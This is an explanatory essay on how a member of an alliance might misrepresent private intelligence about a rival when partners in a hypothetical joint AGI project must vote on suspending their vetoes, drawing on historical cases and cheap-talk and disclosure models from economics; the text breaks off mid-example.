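# Strategic misrepresentation of private intelligence among alliance partners

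## What is at stake when one partner alone holds intelligence about a rival?

Members of an alliance often depend on one member for what they know about a common rival. Private intelligence is evidence that a member's partners can see only if it shares it. The member misrepresents that evidence when it deliberately leads its partners to a false belief, whether by fabricating, exaggerating, understating or leaving things out. Historians know the problem from the record of military intelligence, and economists study a general form of it, as communication between someone who knows a fact and someone who must act on it. The problem would arise again if allied states built advanced AI together.

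Suppose that nine states own and govern a joint AI project, and that their votes can block its major decisions. The largest member raises an alarm, telling the other eight that a rival is four months from breakout, a rapid move to AI capability that would put the alliance at a serious disadvantage. It says that its evidence comes from a person inside the rival's programme, who would be exposed if it shared that evidence. It asks for a six-month veto suspension, during which the project would act without the consent its rules normally require and the largest member would, in practice, direct it. If the partners refuse and the alarm is true, the rival may pull ahead while they argue, but if they agree and it is false, they have given up their say for nothing and may not get it back.

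### The votes that an alarm could move

No joint AI project exists, so any statement about how its members would behave is an inference. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out voting rules that can be used to reason about one. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

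The plan has nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% is for countries that follow the project's rules, and later buyers can take the remaining 23%. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies may buy shares without getting a vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US would make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, what limits to set on its values, and when to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

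A major decision needs the support of six of the nine founders, so any four can block it, and New Zealand's refusal counts for as much as Japan's. The US is the only founder that can block one alone, because all the other holders together have 48% of the votes and would need 66.7%. To pass a major decision, the US needs the support of five of its eight partners.

A veto suspension would remove both tests and leave only the simple majority, which the US already has. The suspension would probably count as a treaty amendment, which the plan lists as a major decision. The US would therefore have to use the alarm to persuade five partners once, and would not need to persuade anyone again until the suspension ended.

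The safeguard is weaker under some readings of the plan. The draft treaty in the note's appendix includes the two-thirds vote share but not the count of founders, so the eight partners could not block anything with their 15%. The US could also pass the vote test alone if companies bought the whole 23% and the count ignored their shares, because it would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%.

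Forethought adds physical checks in case the US tries to seize the project. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, and unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. A suspension broad enough to let one member run the system at full speed would probably also have to unlock the weights, and partners cannot recall a copy once it exists.

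This matters more because the partners' influence is already narrow. The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries a real say over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day. Suspending their vetoes over those decisions would take away nearly all their power.

Allies have accepted a weakening veto before, in Intelsat, the plan's model, which set up the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US held 60.1% of the votes under the early rules, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Every member could verify that 60 days had passed, but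 if an alarm suspends the veto, only the member holding the intelligence can see what triggered it.

### Who would hold the evidence

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Vucetic writes in *The Five Eyes Book* (2024) that their intelligence agencies have long pooled their capabilities, expertise and analysis. Security ministers from the five countries met in Sydney in August 2026 with AI on the agenda, according to the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026).

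All five members of Five Eyes are founders in Forethought's plan, partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. But the plan needs six founders, so even if the US convinced every Five Eyes partner, it would still need Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, which are outside those arrangements. Britain and Australia could not simply pass US intelligence on to them, because originator control requires the consent of the service that supplied it.

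The US might also be the only member with staff assigned to track the rival. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that a US government project include a division to track adversaries' AI progress and plan for an adversary's development of AGI. The proposal is for a national project, but if a joint project grew out of it, the division that judged how close the rival was could still answer to the US, the member with the most to gain from an alarm.

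Some partners already worry about this kind of dependence. Greenspon (2026) reports in *Carney's Quiet Push to Diversify Canada's Intelligence Ties* that Canada is deepening its intelligence ties beyond the Five Eyes as it reconsiders how far it can rely on Washington's assessments.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals, is the nearest thing to an AI alliance today, though it is not a joint AI project. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) describes American plans to exclude countries that also sign up with the other side. The US also warns other governments about its rival. Satter (2026) reported on a cable that told American diplomats to warn of the risks of using AI models "distilled" from American ones, that is, trained on their output. American companies sell competing models, so the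 warning serves a commercial interest, but it could still be true. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China, which has its own interest, rejects the underlying accusation.

### Misrepresentation and honest error

Suppose the member has one intercepted message, in which a rival official says breakout is eighteen months away, and two satellite images that show the necessary data centre half built. Its analysts think the official's date is about as likely as not to be right. The report to the partners could go wrong in six ways.

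- Fabrication: the member says that a defector has confirmed the date, and there is no defector.
- Exaggeration: it turns eighteen months into four.
- Understatement: it tells the partners that the rival needs at least five years.
- Selective disclosure: it hands over the message and keeps back the images.
- False confidence: it gives the date correctly and calls it certain.
- Honest error: it passes on everything, doubts included, and the official turns out to have been boasting.

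In a chapter excerpted by the public broadcaster VPM as *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes deception from honest error by whether speakers state what they believe, regardless of whether they prove to be right. He divides deception into lying, spinning (stressing helpful facts and playing down awkward ones) and concealment. He argues that leaders usually prefer spinning and concealment because lies carry more shame and can be hard to tell without getting caught. If he is right, alliance partners should expect slanted or incomplete intelligence more often than fabricated intelligence.

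The Gulf of Tonkin affair shows how far selective reporting of intelligence can go. In August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer, the US government announced a second attack, this time on two destroyers. Hanyok concludes in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history based on the intercepted communications, that there was no second attack. Staff at the National Security Agency kept nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their summary reports and passed on only what supported the claim. They fabricated nothing, but they took real fragments out of context. The claim helped to win a resolution from Congress that let President Johnson use military force in Southeast Asia as he saw fit. The agency misled officials in its own government, which had far better access to the files than a foreign partner would have.

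Mearsheimer thinks an audience can defend itself fairly well against spinning and concealment by asking for more information, doing its own research or listening to people with the opposite slant. Those defences suit a public debate better than a secret briefing, where the partners may have no sources of their own. They may also not know what to ask, which he concedes can be true of audiences generally.

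False confidence is a separate fault because a government can believe its conclusion and still overstate the evidence for it. In the introduction to *Why Leaders Lie*, Mearsheimer recalls that officials who pressed for the 2003 invasion of Iraq said they were certain it had weapons of mass destruction and had hard evidence of them, but searchers found none.

Exaggeration and honest error are sometimes hard to tell apart even decades later. In 1960 the American services estimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have by the middle of 1961. The Air Force confidently said about 200, and the Army and Navy about 50, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the "missile gap". They had little evidence beyond a few test flights and rough figures for factory capacity. The next year, new information cut the estimate to between 10 and 25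 launchers, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the State Department. The Air Force stood to gain funding if the Soviet force was large, and its figure was at least eight times the revised estimate. But the Army and Navy, which were competing for the same budget and had no such reason to inflate the threat, still gave a figure at least twice the revised estimate. Self-interest may explain why the Air Force's figure was higher than the others, but it does not explain why all three services overestimated.

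### Reasons to overstate and to understate

*Rationalist explanations for war*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, argues that adversarial states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Partners share more interests than adversaries do, but they would still have plenty to disagree about in a joint AI project.

The plainest reason for a member to overstate a threat is control, since under Forethought's rules a suspension would turn a member that needs five partners into one that needs none. Another reason is money. The plan calls for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, with half the computing power on American soil, and an alarm is an argument for spending sooner. A member may also sincerely want to move faster. Forethought lists bureaucracy and the risk of falling behind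 competitors among the drawbacks of an international project, and a member that thought its partners dangerously slow might slant the evidence for what it believed was their own good.

A member could also have reasons to play a threat down. It might want to avoid the likely response, such as an export ban if it sells chip-making equipment or a military confrontation if it is close to the rival. Or it might want to contribute less and let partners that are more worried pay for a defence that protects it too. The member holding the evidence need not be the US. Understatement is also harder to catch than exaggeration, because a member that raises an alarm makes a request that partners can examine, while one that plays down a threat may ask for nothing.

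### The basic terms

Partners who hear an alarm start from a prior, the probability they gave to breakout being near before the alarm. The posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which connects the two, is how many times as likely the member is to raise the alarm when breakout is near as when it is not. Suppose the prior is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the partners think the ratio is 3, they multiply the odds by 3 to get 3 to 9, a posterior of 25%. If they think the member is equally likely to raise the alarm in either case, the ratio is 1, and even a grave briefing leaves them at 10%.

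Bias is the gap between the action the reporting member wants and the action its partners would want if they knew what it knows. Even an honest member can have a large bias. If the member wants a nine-month suspension and its partners would want three months after seeing all its intelligence, the bias is six months.

Cheap talk is a report that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, binds no one and cannot be checked. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) show when it works using the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company that must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she tells the truth and the company believes her. This is an equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing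 from what she says. When a speaker's bias is moderate, an imprecise report can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners take words at their usual meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

Checkable evidence is material whose truth the receiver can test, so a member can withhold it but cannot invent it. An example would be a satellite image of a site that partners can photograph themselves. Kartik modelled senders who face a penalty for lying. He treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as opposite extremes and finds that senders inflate their claims in cases between the two.

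A costly signal is an action that a truthful member would take but a lying one would not, because of what it would expect to lose. The member in the scene above might agree to forfeit part of its voting share if no sign of the breakout had appeared within a year. A member that had made the story up would expect to lose those votes and so have reason to refuse, but one that was honestly mistaken would agree and then lose them.

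## How much can partners learn from a report they cannot check?

Partners can still learn something from cheap talk by considering what the reporting member would gain from being believed. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a listener who reasons this way about a biased speaker learns only which of several ranges the truth lies in, but learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

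Crawford and Sobel's simplest case fits the alliance if partners choose how long a suspension to grant. The rival's progress runs from 0, nowhere near breakout, to 1, on the verge of it. The member knows the exact position, while its partners think every position equally likely. The partners choose a response on the same scale, where 0 is no suspension and 1 is twelve months. They want the response to equal the rival's progress, and their loss is the square of the gap, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The member wants a response higher than that by b, its bias, which everyone knows. If b is 0.05, the member wants a suspension about 18 days longer than its partners would want if they knew the rival's progress.

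### Why exact reports collapse into grades

Exact reporting is not an equilibrium unless the bias is zero. Suppose the partners believed any figure the member gave them. If the rival's progress were 0.50, the member would want a response of 0.55 and would report 0.55. Partners who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the member would report 0.60 instead. Whatever correction the partners applied, the member would prefer some other report that got it a response slightly above the true figure.

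Reporting in broad grades can be an equilibrium because it makes a small exaggeration impossible. Suppose the member can call the threat low, serious or grave, and the partners respond with 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. If the rival's progress is 0.40, the truthful grade is serious, and the member wants a response of 0.45. Calling the threat serious gets it 0.15 less than it wants, while calling it grave gets it 0.283 more, so it does better by telling the truth.

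The boundaries between grades depend on one condition. At a boundary, the member must be indifferent between the grade below and the grade above, or it would change its report when progress was slightly to one side. Call three successive boundaries x, y and z. Partners who hear the lower grade respond with its midpoint, (x + y)/2, which minimises their expected loss, and those who hear the higher grade respond with (y + z)/2. When progress is y, the member wants y + b, which must lie halfway between the two responses:

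y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Rearranging gives z − y = (y − x) + 4b, so each grade is 4b wider than the one below it.

This limits the number of grades. If the lowest has width L, the N grades have widths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. The widths must add up to 1, so NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L must be more than zero, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. With b at 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so the scale can have at most three grades. Their widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. The partners respond to the three grades with suspensions of about 0.8, 3.6 and 8.8 months.

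With no report, the variance of the rival's progress is 1/12, or 0.0833. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the variance that remains after a report with N grades as 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. With the three grades here, it is 0.0159, so the report removes about four fifths of the partners' uncertainty. The first term, 0.0093, would remain even if the grades were equally wide. Making the widths unequal adds the other 0.0067, which the partners have to accept to keep the member honest.

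The top grade covers the widest range of threats, so partners learn least about how serious the threat is when the member calls it grave. Partners who hear that the threat is low know the right length of suspension to within 1.6 months, but if they hear that it is grave, the right length could be anything from 5.6 to 12 months. The member may add a figure, such as four months to breakout, but it would have the same reason to give that figure for any threat in the top grade, so the figure adds nothing to calling the threat grave. If the member wants to play the threat down, with a bias of −0.05, the order reverses and the most reassuring grade is the widest, covering everything from 0 to 0.533.

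The partners' average response is 0.5, the same as the rival's average progress, so the member's bias gains it no extra suspension on average. The member also suffers from its partners' ignorance, since its expected loss is 0.0184, against 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting exactly. A member with a small bias therefore has good reason of its own to look for ways to prove what it knows.

### How quickly a larger bias destroys information

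| Bias | On a twelve-month scale | Most grades possible | Share of scale in top grade | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 days | 7 | 26% | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 18 days | 3 | 53% | 0.0159 |
| 0.12 | 1.4 months | 2 | 74% | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 2.4 months | 2 | 90% | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 3 months or more | 1 | 100% | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.20, the member can tell its partners only whether the rival is in the lowest tenth of the scale. The partners can believe the member when it says the rival poses almost no threat, because it would not want them to think so if that were false. At a bias of 0.25, the partners learn nothing from the report.

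How much partners can learn depends on the size of the bias relative to the range of possible responses. A bias of six months is 0.5 on a twelve-month scale, twice the level at which talk becomes useless. If suspensions could last up to two years, the same bias would be 0.25, exactly at that level, and the partners would still learn nothing.

These limits apply to a member that pursues its interests perfectly. Real speakers often reveal more. People do so in laboratory experiments, and Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found the same with language models in *Truthful AI Advisors*.

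Partners may also learn less than the table allows. If they ignore every report, the member has no reason to match its reports to the truth, so the partners are right to ignore them. This uninformative equilibrium, which economists call babbling, exists at any level of bias. Jain and Roy expect the most informative equilibrium instead, partly because both sides prefer it. They also reject any equilibrium in which a member that saw no threat would rather its partners knew that. With a bias of 0.05, such a member wants a response of 0.05. Partners who ignore its report respond with 0.5, and it would prefer the zero they would choose if they knew the truth, so babbling fails the test. With three grades, the response is 0.067, which is closer to what the member wants than zero is, so that equilibrium passes. This is a reason to expect two governments on good terms to find the more informative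 equilibrium. After a bad quarrel over intelligence, though, the partners might stop listening and the member might stop taking care over what it told them.

In *Has the Cyber Warfare Threat been Overstated?*, Ma, Chen and Krings apply the same model to assessments of cyber threats, where the speaker might be a lobbyist and the listener a government. They find that the two can reach an equilibrium, but that the speaker's bias makes some loss of information hard to avoid. This result is theoretical and does not measure how far anyone has exaggerated. In the equilibrium, the government allows for the bias, so it loses detail but does not overestimate the threat on average. A lobbyist could systematically mislead the government only if the government misjudged the lobbyist's interests or took the claims at face value.

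### When the decision is yes or no

In the opening scene, the member asks for a fixed six-month suspension, which its partners can only accept or refuse. Suppose the member wants control of the project, and therefore wants the suspension whether or not breakout is near. If one report made approval more likely than another, the member would make that report either way. The likelihood ratio would therefore be 1, and the partners would learn nothing. More detail would not help, because the member could supply the same detail if the alarm were false.

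Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, using a model of two groups that may fight. Some groups always fight, while others prefer peace if they expect the other side to hold back. Before both sides act, one can send the other a message that does not itself affect either side's payoff. Every sender wants the receiver to hold back, a peaceful one because that makes peace possible and an aggressive one because it can then attack an opponent that is off guard. Both would send whichever message was more reassuring, so the receiver learns nothing. These senders want to reassure an opponent, whereas the member wants to alarm its friends, but the proof requires only that every kind of sender want the same response. They also find that the receiver can learn something if the reassuring message is even slightly easier to send for a sender with peaceful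 intentions and no reason for alarm.

Talk alone also fails in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013), which models two countries that are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker. Each may be certain that cooperation would benefit it but unsure what the other believes about its beliefs. That doubt is enough to prevent cooperation, even if one country can speak first. Acharya and Ramsay note that earlier work found talk more useful when countries were unsure of each other's costs of arming. Talk therefore does not always fail between adversaries, and this result is even weaker evidence that it fails between allies.

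A yes-or-no alarm can be quite informative if the member wants a suspension only in some cases. Suppose that a suspension benefits the partners if the rival's progress is above 0.6 and benefits the member if it is above 0.4, with gains that grow steadily beyond those points. The member raises the alarm whenever progress is above 0.4. Without the alarm, the partners would expect progress of 0.5 on average and refuse. When they hear it, they know that progress is between 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.7, so they approve. In a third of the cases where they approve, progress is below 0.6 and they would have refused if they had known, but they still do better by following the alarm than by ignoring it.

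If the member wanted a suspension whenever progress was above 0.1, the average after an alarm would be only 0.55 and the partners would refuse. The alarm works only if the member's threshold is at least 0.2. It can therefore work with a gap of almost 0.4 between the two thresholds, which is wider than the graded reports allow. So partners need to know whether the member would refrain from asking for a suspension in any plausible state of the rival's programme. They have to judge that from the member's interests, because its own answer would be cheap talk too.

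A third option can make even a member with fixed preferences informative. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) gives an example with two equally likely states of the world and a policy that suits each. The receiver adopts a policy only if it is at least 60% confident that the policy is right, and otherwise takes the third option, doing nothing. The adviser values the first policy at 4, the second at 3 and inaction at 1, whatever the truth. In equilibrium, the adviser always recommends the first policy when it is right. When it is wrong, the adviser still recommends it two thirds of the time and recommends the second policy the other third. A receiver who hears the first policy recommended is exactly 60% confident in it and adopts it two thirds of the time. The adviser therefore expects 3 from either recommendation and has no reason to lie more often.

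Partners in a joint AI project might copy this by offering the member something else it values, such as more money for computing power, when the member reports that the rival is further away. The member would then have a reason to sometimes admit that breakout was not near. But if the member mainly wanted control, the offer would have to be worth a lot to it.

### What changes with less tidy assumptions

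Partners seldom know a member's bias exactly, and their uncertainty can help them. Suppose they think the member is equally likely to be sincere, raising the alarm only when breakout is near, or to raise it regardless. An alarm is then twice as likely if breakout is near as if it is not, so a prior of 10% rises to 18%. If they are 90% sure that the member is sincere, an alarm is ten times as likely, and the same prior rises to 53%. Jain and Roy cite earlier work in which a listener also gains from not knowing the bias when reports have several levels.

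Public news can also change the bias. In Jain and Roy's main example, a company must decide how much to expand and relies on advice from a regional manager. The manager wants a larger division, especially when demand is strong. If the company commissions a study that fully reveals demand, it can learn from the manager which of five levels local conditions fall into when demand is weak, but nothing about those conditions when demand is strong. By the same logic, news that made control of an AI project more valuable would make its largest member's reports less informative, even if the news had nothing to do with the rival.

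The basic model also assumes that the member knows the rival's progress exactly, which no intelligence service does. Partners can learn more from a member that knows less. Suppose the member can tell only which quarter of the scale the rival is in. With a bias of 0.05, it reports honestly, because the midpoints of the quarters are 0.25 apart. Reporting the next quarter up would overshoot by 0.20, while telling the truth falls short by only 0.05. The remaining variance is 0.0052, about a third of what the fully informed member leaves. This works only if the partners know how little the member can see. If they suspect that it has a better source, its reports can again convey only the broader grades.

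#### More than one report

Allies rarely share just one report. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, study an expert who repeatedly warns of an adversary that can choose when to attack. The adversary can delay so that the warnings seem false and the listener grows tired of them. The delays also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because the expert wants to avoid too many false alarms. A rival in AI development that learned of an alarm might hold back a new model to make the member that raised it look foolish. Partners should therefore be slow to treat a quiet few months as proof that the member lied.

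A neutral mediator can also help by listening to the member and passing on a deliberately blurred version of its report. The member then gains less from exaggerating, because it cannot be sure what the partners will hear. Under the best possible mediation, the remaining variance is b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 0.05 this is 0.0158, hardly better than direct talk. At 0.25, where direct talk is useless, mediation leaves a variance of 0.0625, compared with 0.0833 under direct talk. The mediator would have to follow a fixed rule that both sides trusted, and the member would have to trust the mediator with its report.

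#### More than one question

A member that wants to alarm its partners as much as possible may still be honest about which of two threats is further along. Suppose a rival's progress on chips and on software is independently and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the member says only which is further along. The partners then expect progress of 2/3 on that one and 1/3 on the other. These expectations add up to 1 whichever one the member names, so a member that cares only about the total has no reason to lie. The partners learn where to direct their effort, but not whether the overall threat is large enough to justify a suspension.

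The method fails if the member cares more about one answer. For example, a member that wants export controls on chips might always name chips. Partners may not know whether the member has such a preference, and this uncertainty also hurts them here, although it helped them with the simple alarm. Arieli and colleagues cite a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that communication of this kind conveys no information when the receiver is unsure of the sender's preferences in a certain way.

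#### Partners with information of their own

Partners who have their own evidence usually get vaguer reports. Arieli and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which better information on the receiver's side typically leads the sender to communicate less. If partners give the report less weight, the reporting member must exaggerate more to move them by the same amount, which has the same effect as a larger bias. As a rough illustration, if the partners give half the weight to their own unbiased estimate, a bias of 0.05 works like one of 0.10, and the maximum number of grades the report can use falls from three to two.

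Moreno de Barreda, in *Cheap talk with two-sided private information*, identifies an effect in the other direction. The partners' own evidence helps them choose well after a vague report, so vagueness does the member less harm. But the member cannot see that evidence, so it is also less certain how they will respond to a vague report. If it dislikes risk, it therefore has a reason to be more precise. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of evidence. In some cases the benefit of the partners' information is smaller than the loss from the communication it prevents, and both sides are worse off.

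Even a little private information held by the receiver can upset an equilibrium that requires the adviser to be indifferent between its messages in both states. In the example with two policies, the adviser's best equilibrium survives because one of its messages reveals the truth completely. Arieli and colleagues then add an option that the adviser likes least and that the receiver chooses if it is at least 80% sure of the second state. Fully revealing that state would now lead the receiver to choose this option, so the adviser has to mix its messages in both states and must be indifferent between them in both. A receiver with a little evidence of its own responds differently on average in each state, which makes this indifference impossible at the adviser's best outcome. A less favourable equilibrium survives, worth 2 to the adviser instead of 3.

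None of this makes an alarm informative when the member raising it wants the suspension whatever the truth. Partners with their own satellite images would approve the suspension more often when the images supported the alarm, but a more alarming report would still help the member in every case, so it would always make one. The partners would decide better because of the images and would learn nothing more from the report.

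## What changes when the evidence can be shown?

A member that wants a suspension regardless of the truth cannot persuade its partners by talking, but it may persuade them with evidence they can check. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show how this works between sellers and buyers. If a seller cannot lie, and buyers know that the seller is fully informed, it ends up revealing everything, including the faults.

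### Why a member would show even weak evidence

Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or write "at least three apples" on it, but may not write anything false. A buyer who sees no label concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so might as well give the true number.

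The same reasoning applies to an alarm. Suppose again that the rival's progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that partners respond with the progress they expect. The member wants the highest response it can get, and it has a finding that proves the exact figure. If it showed only findings above 0.8, partners who saw nothing would expect 0.4, so a member with a finding of 0.6 would do better to show it. If it showed everything above 0.4, partners who saw nothing would expect 0.2, so it would want to show findings between 0.2 and 0.4 as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when partners take silence to mean 0, the worst case for the member's argument.

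Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short general proof that the member hides no finding above the bottom of the scale. The member shows any finding higher than the response it would get by staying silent, so every finding it hides is at or below that response. If it hid anything above the bottom of the scale, the average of the hidden findings would be lower than the response. But partners respond to silence with exactly that average, so this is impossible.

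The size of the member's bias no longer matters. With cheap talk, a bias of three months on a twelve-month scale was enough to make its reports uninformative, but with evidence partners learn everything, however much the member wants to alarm them. They need to know only that it wants a higher response than they do. Evidence can also inform partners who have stopped listening after a quarrel. Milgrom rejects the babbling equilibrium when evidence is available because no sensible buyer would ignore precise proof.

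Grossman's argument depends on claims that an outsider can easily check. A diamond's weight qualifies, but a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers does not, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. Similarly, "the rival has installed this many chips at this site" is easier to check than "the rival is near breakout." In Grossman's argument, buyers can also check after the sale, since a seller can guarantee the diamond's weight and take it back if it falls short. Partners may be unable to reverse a suspension, so they would need to check before voting.

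### When partners do not know whether the member has evidence

A seller of apples obviously knows how many are in the box, but an intelligence service may have found nothing and cannot easily prove that. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that company managers hold back forecasts that would move the share price because investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

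In the alliance, let p be the probability that the member has no finding, and suppose it shows only findings above a cut-off, T. Partners who see nothing are then unsure which of two things has happened. With probability p, the member has no finding, and expected progress is 1/2. With probability (1 − p)T, it is hiding one, and expected progress is T/2. At the cut-off the member must be indifferent between showing its finding and staying silent, so the response to silence must equal T:

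T = [p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

The solution is T = √p / (1 + √p), and the member shows nothing with probability √p.

| Chance that the member has a finding | Cut-off for showing it | How often it shows nothing | Share of silences that hide a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.333 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

If the member has a 50% chance of having a finding, it shows findings above 0.414 and hides lower ones, which are more reassuring. A member with proof that progress was only 0.10 would therefore keep quiet, and its partners would respond with a suspension of about five months instead of just over one. If the partners were 90% sure that the member had a finding, the cut-off would fall to 0.24 and the member could hide much less. Partners therefore gain from knowing what the member collects, even when they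 cannot see the results.

When evidence can be checked, a member can't invent findings but can still withhold them. Partners who understand this lower their estimate from 0.5 to 0.414 when they see nothing, so they are still right on average. The lower estimate hurts a member that truly has no finding. A member hides only findings below a cut-off, which is always under 0.5, so it never hides a finding more alarming than its partners already expected.

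Companies seem to be franker than the theory predicts. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of this kind cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue if they keep quiet. Alliance partners could hardly sue an intelligence service, so a government might be less frank than a company.

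### When the member can choose among several findings

A service usually has many documents, only some of which support the alarm. Suppose each one supports it with probability 0.6 if breakout is near and 0.3 if it is not. A supporting document then doubles the odds that breakout is near, and any other document multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

Suppose the member shows its partners three documents that support the alarm. If it has no others, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a prior of 10% rises to 47%. If it is also withholding two that do not support the alarm, the ratio is only 2.6, and the probability should rise only to 22%. Partners who know that there are five documents will reach 22%, because they will assume that the missing two do not help the member's case. Partners who think there are only three will be more than twice as confident as they should be, even though every document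 they saw was genuine. The summaries of the Gulf of Tonkin intercepts misled their readers in much the same way.

Milgrom's result therefore requires that the buyer can verify both each item and the statement "I have reported everything I know." When an intelligence service makes that statement, it may be harder to verify than any single document. Milgrom suggests that one could model uncertainty about how much information the seller has, but he does not do so.

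A short briefing creates a similar problem even when partners know how much intelligence the member has. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few items, and the seller picks the most favourable. The buyer assumes that each missing item is no better than the least favourable one shown. Partners who see the three most alarming reports out of forty should likewise assume that the other thirty-seven are no more alarming than the least alarming of the three, and should give the three much less weight than three chosen at random.

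### When showing evidence exposes its source

The member may also have an innocent reason to stay silent. Publishing intelligence can alert a rival to a leak and lead it to close off the source, according to the BBC's *Ukraine*, an account of how Western services warned of the 2022 invasion. Sharing it privately with partners is safer, but the risk grows with the number of people who see it.

In Smith's model, a member loses a fixed amount, c, by showing a finding, so it shows only findings that exceed the partners' response to silence by at least c. If progress is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off, T, satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. If the member would give up 3.6 months of suspension to protect its source, c is 0.3, and it hides every finding below 0.6. Partners respond to silence with 0.3, so a member with a finding of 0.55 gets a response that is much too low by the partners' own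 standards. If c is 0.5 or more, the member shows nothing.

Smith notes that this model is often criticised for assuming that a member loses the same amount by showing any finding. It may well lose the most by showing the most alarming ones, because few people inside a rival's programme would know of an imminent breakout. Suppose the member loses nothing by showing findings up to 0.8, but showing anything higher would endanger a source whose safety it values at 0.6, or about seven months of suspension. In equilibrium, the member shows findings between 0.43 and 0.8 and hides the rest. Nearly a third of its silences would then conceal a finding from the top fifth of the scale, so partners who always took silence as reassuring would make their worst mistakes when the threat was gravest.

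In the opening scene, the member says it cannot show its evidence without exposing the person who supplied it. This explanation is cheap talk, because a member with no source could give it too. The partners should not raise their estimate because of it unless they have another reason to think the source exists. They also should not treat the refusal as proof of a lie, since an honest member might have to refuse.

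A service might prefer never to show anything, even when it has nothing to hide. Partners who interpret silence correctly respond with 0.5 on average, whatever the member's disclosure policy. A member that only wants a high response therefore gains nothing on average by showing its findings, and it loses sources. Smith likewise concludes that companies would do better to commit in advance to silence. The argument is weaker for a member that also wants its partners to respond correctly.

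The risk of showing evidence depends on who the partners are. States share intelligence when they are confident that the recipient will not divulge it, as the political scientist James Igoe Walsh explains in Oxford Research Group's *Intelligence Sharing*. Suppose each partner in the joint AI project had an independent 5% chance of leaking the evidence. The risk of a leak would be 23% if the member showed it to the five partners whose support it needed, and 34% if it showed all eight. The member could have a good security reason to leave three partners out. But it could also leave out the three most likely to find a flaw, and they couldn't tell which reason was the real one.

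### Two countries that each have secret intelligence

*National Responses to Transnational Terrorism* (Jensen 2012) compares cheap talk with verifiable sharing when two countries face the same terrorist group. Each country has a private signal about how much damage the group could do, and decides separately whether to pay for better defences at home. The group can attack once. If only one country has invested, the group attacks the other. Otherwise, it is equally likely to attack either.

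Defences therefore push the attack onto the neighbour. Suppose they cost 1 and halve the chance that an attack succeeds, and both countries know that a successful attack would do damage of 3. If neither invests, each expects to lose 1.5. If one invests, it loses only the 1 it spent, while the other loses 3. Each country does better by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest and each expects to lose 1.75, which is more than if neither had invested.

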